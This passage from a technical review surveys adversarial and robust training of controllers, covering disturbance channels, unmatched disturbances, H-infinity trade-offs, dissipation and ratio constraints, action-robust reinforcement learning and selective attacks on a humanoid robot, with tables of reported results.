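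Even here, training with random disturbances didn't always protect against deliberate ones. A walker trained with random action noise scored 899 against the strongest attack, no better than with ordinary training. Random noise did improve the hopper's score, from 1,473 to 1,773.

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) let the adversary change only the environment. Their controller plays *Overcooked*, a game in which two characters make soup in a small kitchen. Before each game, the adversary makes up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. These changes ruined most games. In one kitchen, they cut an undefended controller's score from 550 to 5.

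One of the defenses tested was RADIAL, an existing method that trains controllers to resist small adversarial changes in their observations. The attack therefore used a channel that was new to these controllers. The disturbances weren't comparable in size, since RADIAL's training changed each input by at most 1/255, while the attack added whole objects.

Some protection carried over. Under attack, RADIAL beat the undefended controller in five of the six kitchens, by 53 to 9 in one, though in another of the five the difference was within the margin of error. In the sixth kitchen it did worse, scoring 15 against 39. In normal games it scored 20% to 45% lower than the undefended controller. When Wang and Liu instead trained controllers on altered kitchens, those controllers scored about two to ten times as much as RADIAL under attack, and scores in normal games went up.

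The partial success may have occurred because adding objects to the environment worked much like a false observation. The objects seldom got in the characters' way, and did harm mainly because the controller had never seen such a kitchen.

### Tested and untested combinations

The next table sorts the results for learned controllers by channel. Each entry compares a controller trained on the disturbance in the left column with an ordinary one when both face the disturbance at the top. "Parameters" means physical properties such as mass, length and friction.

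| Trained on | Actions | Observations | Forces | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Better | No gain | No gain | Mixed |
| Forces | Worse | No gain | Better | Better |
| Observations | Not measured | Mixed | Not measured | Not measured |
| Parameters | Probably better | Probably better | Better | Mixed |

Most of the entries for transfer between different channels are based on a single cart-pole, and the quadrotor results show that they may not hold for harder tasks. The evidence is strongest for transfer between forces and parameters, in both directions, as the equivalence between forces and mass errors would suggest. Results are most uneven for training on actions, which produced large gains on the hopper in some friction tests and none in others.

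The largest gap is in the third row. None of these studies trained a controller against false sensor readings and then tested it with motor errors, outside forces or wrong masses. Filling the gap would require training a separate controller for each channel and testing each one on all the channels. The disturbances should reduce an ordinary controller's reward by the same percentage in each channel, since equal numbers in different units mean little. Each controller should also face several adversaries. Otherwise, overfitting to one adversary could be mistaken for a failure of robustness to transfer between channels.

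## What a wider adversary costs

One response to the gaps in that table is to let the adversary act on every channel at once. The two-state example showed one drawback, since guarding both channels roughly doubled the certified gain. A wider adversary can also cause harm that no controller could prevent, and it can overwhelm a controller during training. Researchers have proposed remedies, but most limit the adversary in another way.

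### Disturbances that no controller can cancel

Suppose a boat has to hold its position in a current. Let x₁ be its position, x₂ its speed through the water, u the engine's thrust, w₁ the speed of the current and w₂ the push of the wind. Ignoring drag, and choosing units in which the boat's mass is 1,

dx₁/dt = x₂ + w₁

dx₂/dt = u + w₂

The wind is a matched disturbance, which the thrust can cancel, but the current is unmatched. If the current is a steady 0.5, the boat has to keep moving through the water at x₂ = −0.5 to stay in place, so no controller can hold both states at zero.

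Letting the adversary act through the current, w₁, sets a lower bound on the worst-case gain. If x₂ counts as output, the gain through w₁ is at least 1 for every controller that keeps the boat near its target, because x₂ must average −w₁ over a long run. The gain through w₂ has no such bound, because strong enough feedback can make it as small as the designer likes.

The unavoidable harm can also hide differences between controllers. With u = −x₁ − kx₂ and x₂ as the only output, the gain from the wind alone is 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 0.01 for k = 100. If the wind and the current share one energy budget, the worst-case gain is exactly 1 for both controllers, because the adversary's best strategy is to put all the energy into a steady current. Minimizing only this worst-case gain therefore gives no reason to choose k = 100, even though it resists the wind better.

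*Sliding Mode Control for Systems with Mismatched Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2021) studies a nonlinear system with the same structure. Sliding mode control forces the state onto a chosen line, x₂ = −cx₁, and keeps it there. On that line dx₁/dt = −cx₁ + w₁, so x₁ settles at w₁/c instead of zero. With c = 5 and a current of 0.5, the boat stops 0.1 away from its target. A larger c reduces this error but requires more forceful switching, because the controller's gain must exceed c times the largest possible disturbance.

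Another approach is to redefine the state. Let v = x₂ + w₁, which is the boat's speed over the ground. Then

dx₁/dt = v

dv/dt = u + w₂ + dw₁/dt

Every disturbance now enters where the control does, so the controller can cancel them all, given w₂ and the current's rate of change. *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (2019) describes this method and warns that the need for derivatives makes the controller more sensitive to noise. For example, an error in the estimated current that oscillates with an amplitude of 0.01 at 100 radians per second becomes an error with an amplitude of 1 in its derivative. The boat also still moves through the water at −0.5, but the designer no longer requires x₂ to be zero.

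In *An Approach to Mismatched Disturbance Rejection Control for Uncontrollable Systems*, the designer chooses which variables to protect. The controller minimizes their error together with Bu + Ed, the part of the disturbance d that the control u fails to cancel. Bu + Ed can be zero for every disturbance only if the range of E lies within the range of B. The method assumes that the disturbance is measured or predicted by a model. *A Canonical Internal Model for Disturbance Rejection* (2026) instead estimates the disturbance and its derivatives, but only for disturbances made up of sine waves.

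These methods allow disturbances in the unmatched channel but restrict the form they can take. If the adversary could change the current instantaneously, dw₁/dt would be unbounded and no engine could cancel it.

Rejecting even a matched disturbance can take more effort than a motor can deliver. In *Matched Disturbance Rejection for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Coupled Dynamics*, Harandi (2026) describes a controller that can reject matched disturbances that grow forever, but notes that the control effort may then grow forever too. Harandi points out that such disturbances are rare in practice. A strong gust lasting a few seconds is more realistic, and countering it can still exceed the motor's limits.

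### Performance when nobody attacks

A controller that prepares for an adversary usually does worse when the only disturbance is ordinary random noise. Consider a single state with dx/dt = bu + w, where b is the strength of the motor, and a cost of x² + u². Without an adversary, the best controller is u = −x. The controller from the H-infinity game multiplies this command by

r = 1/√(1 − 1/(b²γ²))

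where a smaller γ means a stronger adversary, as before. Under random noise, its average cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the lowest possible cost. The table gives the extra cost.

| Motor strength | γ = 8 | γ = 4 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| b = 0.6 | 0.025% | 0.45% | 18% |

Preparing for a weak adversary raises the controller's cost very little. As γ falls and the adversary gets stronger, the controller moves away from its best setting by an amount roughly proportional to 1/γ². Near that setting, the cost rises with the square of the distance, so the extra cost is roughly proportional to 1/γ⁴. Halving γ multiplies the extra cost by about 16, and by more when the adversary is already strong. A weaker motor has the same effect as a stronger adversary.

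Lee and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems with many states, all of them measured, in which the adversary can push on every state. Their upper and lower bounds on the extra cost both shrink as 1/γ⁴. The bounds also depend on two matrices called controllability gramians. One measures how far the control can move the state in each direction with a given amount of energy. The upper bound is large if the control can hardly move the state in some direction. The other gramian measures how far disturbances can move the state while the ordinary controller is running. The lower bound is large if disturbances can move the state far.

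When sensors don't measure every state, a related quantity called observability matters. It describes how much the measurements reveal about the state. In a one-state estimation problem, Lee and colleagues found that robustness reduces performance more when the sensor responds weakly to the state and when the estimator is close to instability. In a numerical test, their lower bound on this loss followed the true value closely, but their upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. The upper bound can therefore help identify which systems will lose more performance, but it can't reliably predict the size of the loss.

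They also tested a system with two states in which the control acts on the second state, which moves the first by a fraction ρ at each step. As ρ rose from 0.15 to 1, the gap between ordinary and worst-case cost shrank steadily. With a small ρ and a sensor that measured only the first state, poor control and poor measurement compounded each other.

These results measure what is lost by guarding against a stronger adversary, and they suggest limiting its strength. The designer sets the adversary's average power, and an algorithm searches for the matching γ. Lee and colleagues varied this power but did not compare narrow and wide sets of channels. They conclude that the trade-off is severe when disturbances can easily excite some motion of the ordinary controller's loop, which suggests that opening a sensitive channel worsens the trade-off more than opening an insensitive one.

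The extra cost depends on the model being accurate. In another simulation, controllers used a simplified linear model to balance a pole on a cart while a camera tracked one point on the pole. The robust controller was designed for an adversary that could disturb every state and every measurement. The only disturbance in the test was faint random noise, but the robust controller still had a clearly lower cost than the LQG controller at all three camera positions because it better tolerated errors in the linear model. It did about as well as an existing method that combines average and worst-case goals.

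### When the adversary learns faster than the controller

In reinforcement learning, a strong adversary can also keep the controller from learning. Balancing a double pendulum, one rod hinged on top of another, takes precise control, but almost any push will topple it, so an adversary learns its task long before the controller does. If every run ends in an early fall, the controller gets no examples of sustained balance to learn from.

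Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, restrain both players with an idea from control theory. Let F be a function of the state that is never negative, comparable to stored energy. Suppose that for an output z and every disturbance w,

dF/dt ≤ ½(γ²|w|² − |z|²)

Engineers call this condition a dissipation inequality. If the system starts at rest with F = 0, integrating both sides shows that the output energy is at most γ² times the disturbance energy, so the worst-case gain is at most γ.

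Zhai and colleagues use a discrete-time version of the inequality, with the reward in place of z and sizes in place of squares. They use a neural network to learn F during training, and they subtract from both players' objectives a penalty proportional to how far F rises above what the inequality allows.

The theory doesn't fully cover this training method, so the case for the method depends on its experiments. The theorem requires F to lie between two positive multiples of the reward, but the network learns to match the advantage, which estimates how much better an action is than the controller's average action and is often negative. Also, control theory treats z as an error to keep small, whereas the controller is supposed to make its reward large.

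In those experiments, the adversary pushed on parts of four simulated robots. Zhai and colleagues then changed the masses of two body parts to between 0.1 and 1.9 times their original values, in 100 combinations. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which the controller failed less than 2% of the time.

| Training | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
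| No adversary | 59 | 36 | 67 | 15 |
| Pinto and colleagues' method | 73 | 41 | 83 | 20 |
| Random masses | 78 | 33 | 84 | 22 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77 | 44 | 87 | 38 |

The constraint helped most on the hopper. Random masses did worse than no adversary on the double pendulum, possibly because some of the random pendulums were top-heavy and too hard to balance.

The researchers also raised the limit on the adversary's force. On both pendulums, Pinto and colleagues' method stopped working once the force passed a certain level, while the constrained method kept working at higher levels. The half-cheetah, which is hard to knock over, learned about equally well at every level. The hopper's results fluctuated with both methods.

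A controller trained with the constraint also flew a real quadrotor through two racing gates while carrying loads of up to 99 grams. Its tracking error was lower than a standard PID controller's in pitch (0.22 versus 0.36) and roll (0.12 versus 0.32), but higher in yaw (0.07 versus 0.05). The comparison on the real quadrotor didn't include other adversarial methods.

The constraint lets the designer allow larger forces through the same channels, but it limits the harm that a push of a given size may do. This discourages small pushes that do great damage, so the controller may train on too few of them to learn to resist them.

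### Dividing the damage by the disturbance

Lee and Lee restrain the adversary by changing its goal. Instead of maximizing the total cost J₁, it maximizes J₁/J₂, where J₂ is the total squared disturbance. Both totals give less weight to later steps. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary then adjusts its policy in the direction

(change in J₁)/J₁ − (change in J₂)/J₂

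The adversary seeks to maximize the ratio of the cost to the squared disturbance, so a harder push helps it only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance does. The controller still tries only to reduce the cost, so the ratio affects it only by changing the disturbances it faces. Unlike the dissipation constraint, the ratio objective favors small disturbances that raise the cost a lot.

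Suppose the cost is c₀ without a disturbance and c₀ + aw² with a push of size w. The ratio of cost to w² is then a + c₀/w², which falls as w grows, so the adversary does best by pushing as gently as possible. It gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises faster than the square of the push, for instance because the pendulum falls and incurs a penalty.

In practice, Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. In the example, the adversary then pushes as hard as it can if a is greater than c₀ + 1 and does not push otherwise. The method has no explicit penalty to tune, but the outcome can depend on the units the designer uses for force and cost.

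They tested the method on a single and a double pendulum, each on a cart, with 20 random starts per method. After training, they removed the adversary and applied a constant sideways force. The table shows the average cost on the double pendulum.

| Constant force | Ratio method | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto and colleagues' method) |
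| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto and colleagues' method) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of runs with the ratio method and in at least 54% with the main alternatives. At a force of 6, beyond the range used in training, it fell in 78% of runs even with the ratio method. The controller handled most changes in mass, though its average cost over all the mass combinations was not clearly lower than with random forces. It performed badly when the upper rod was twice as heavy and the lower one half as heavy.

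On the single pendulum, the ratio method had no advantage. Its average cost without a disturbance was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. A fall in this task neither ended the run nor brought a penalty, which fits the example above. The ratio may not explain all of the gain on the double pendulum, because the players in Pinto and colleagues' method took turns learning in blocks of ten episodes, while the players in the ratio method learned at every step.

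Lee and Lee say they achieved their results "without action-space restriction", in contrast to methods that let the adversary change only the controller's actions. But their own adversary had a single channel, a sideways force on one rod, with a hard limit of 2.5 on the single pendulum and 5 on the double one. The experiments therefore show that the ratio can help with one channel, but they don't show that it can restrain a wide adversary. With several channels, J₂ would have to add squared newtons to squared radians, and the designer would again have to decide how to weight them.

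### An adversary that shares the controls

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, accept a narrow adversary and get stronger theory in return. Their adversary can interfere only with the controller's action, in one of two ways:

- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α at each step.
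- In the noisy version, the system always receives a mixture, (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the controller's action and ā is the adversary's.

Suppose a motor can deliver torques between −10 and 10, the controller commands 4, the adversary chooses −10, and α is 0.1. In the probabilistic version, the motor delivers 4 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. In the noisy version, it always delivers 2.6. The average torque is the same, but the probabilistic version resembles an occasional sudden push, while the noisy version resembles a constant force.

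The noisy version may also require the controller to act at random, whereas the probabilistic version always has an optimal fixed rule from states to actions. For example, suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is one half, and the reward is the square of the mixed action. If the adversary can predict the controller's action, it chooses the opposite and the reward is zero. If the controller picks 1 or −1 by tossing a coin, the adversary's best choice is 0, and the reward is 0.25.

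For the probabilistic version with a known model, Tessler and colleagues prove that an algorithm converges to the game's solution. The algorithm repeatedly finds the controller's best response to the current adversary, then improves the adversary by one step. They also trained neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover.

An adversary that can only replace the agent's action, and does so with probability α, changes the probability of any outcome of that step by at most α. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) therefore relates this adversary to a standard set of models whose outcome probabilities differ from the original model's by a limited amount. But that set also contains models that no change of action could produce.

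Pinto and colleagues called an adversary that has the same actions as the controller "naive", comparing the two to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. Later evidence is mixed. Tessler and colleagues' controllers coped better with sudden disturbances and changed masses in simulation, and often did better even without a disturbance. When Zhai and colleagues changed the robots' masses, however, the noisy version did worse than ordinary training on three of the four robots, scoring 47 against 67 on the half-cheetah. They suggest that disturbing the motors of a robot with many joints may not reproduce a change in its mass, which is another instance of the range condition.

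In Lee and Lee's tests, both versions also had higher costs on the undisturbed single pendulum, 4.24 for the probabilistic version and 8.17 for the noisy one. But the probabilistic version had the lowest cost on the double pendulum with the heavy upper rod, 1.65 compared with 6.17 for the ratio method.

### Attacking only at critical moments

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, instead let the adversary act through many channels. It can falsify the robot's readings of its own body and of the terrain, alter the robot's commands, change the settings of its joint controllers and scale its joint torques. The adversary can also switch the whole attack on or off at each step. It is rewarded when the robot falls, tilts, turns sharply or moves up or down quickly, and receives a penalty λ for every step at which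 it attacks. It therefore does best to attack only when it expects the attack to add more than λ to its total reward.

The reason for the switch is that a controller under constant attack learns to treat the attack as normal and moves cautiously all the time instead of fixing its particular weaknesses. Shi and colleagues had kept attacks rare during retraining for a similar reason.

This remedy keeps the widest set of channels of any described here, but it also adds the most limits. Every disturbance has a maximum size, λ restricts the timing, and a penalty keeps the adversary's output from changing abruptly as the robot moves.

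Zhang and colleagues trained controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The adversary attacked rarely on flat ground and more often on difficult terrain. In one simulated run, it did nothing until the robot was about to climb some stairs, then toppled it with a few attacks. Controllers trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs with random disturbances but in none against the learned adversary. Controllers trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% against the adversary. The random disturbances and the adversary used the same channels and limits, so the difference came from the adversary's better choice of disturbances, not from extra channels.

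To test the effect of timing, the researchers also trained controllers against an adversary that attacked at every step. As the researchers raised the attack limits, these controllers got worse at walking undisturbed and fell behind controllers trained with domain randomization. Controllers trained against the selective adversary declined less.

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 made the attacks rarer and improved the controller that tracked whole-body movements. Raising it to 10 made the attacks so rare that the controller learned little from them. The designer therefore has to tune the limit on timing for each task, much like a limit on force.

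On the real robot, the researchers made 20 attempts on each type of terrain:

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The gains on slopes and stairs are large even for 20 attempts, while the difference on grass is only three falls. In another test, a 48-second dance, the robot lost its balance after 26 seconds with the controller trained on random disturbances but completed the dance with the other controller.

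Zhang and colleagues argue that attacking readings and actions together finds more weaknesses than attacking either alone, but they didn't train a controller against attacks on only one. They also left the adversary that attacks at every step out of the hardware tests, so the evidence that selective timing is better comes only from simulation.
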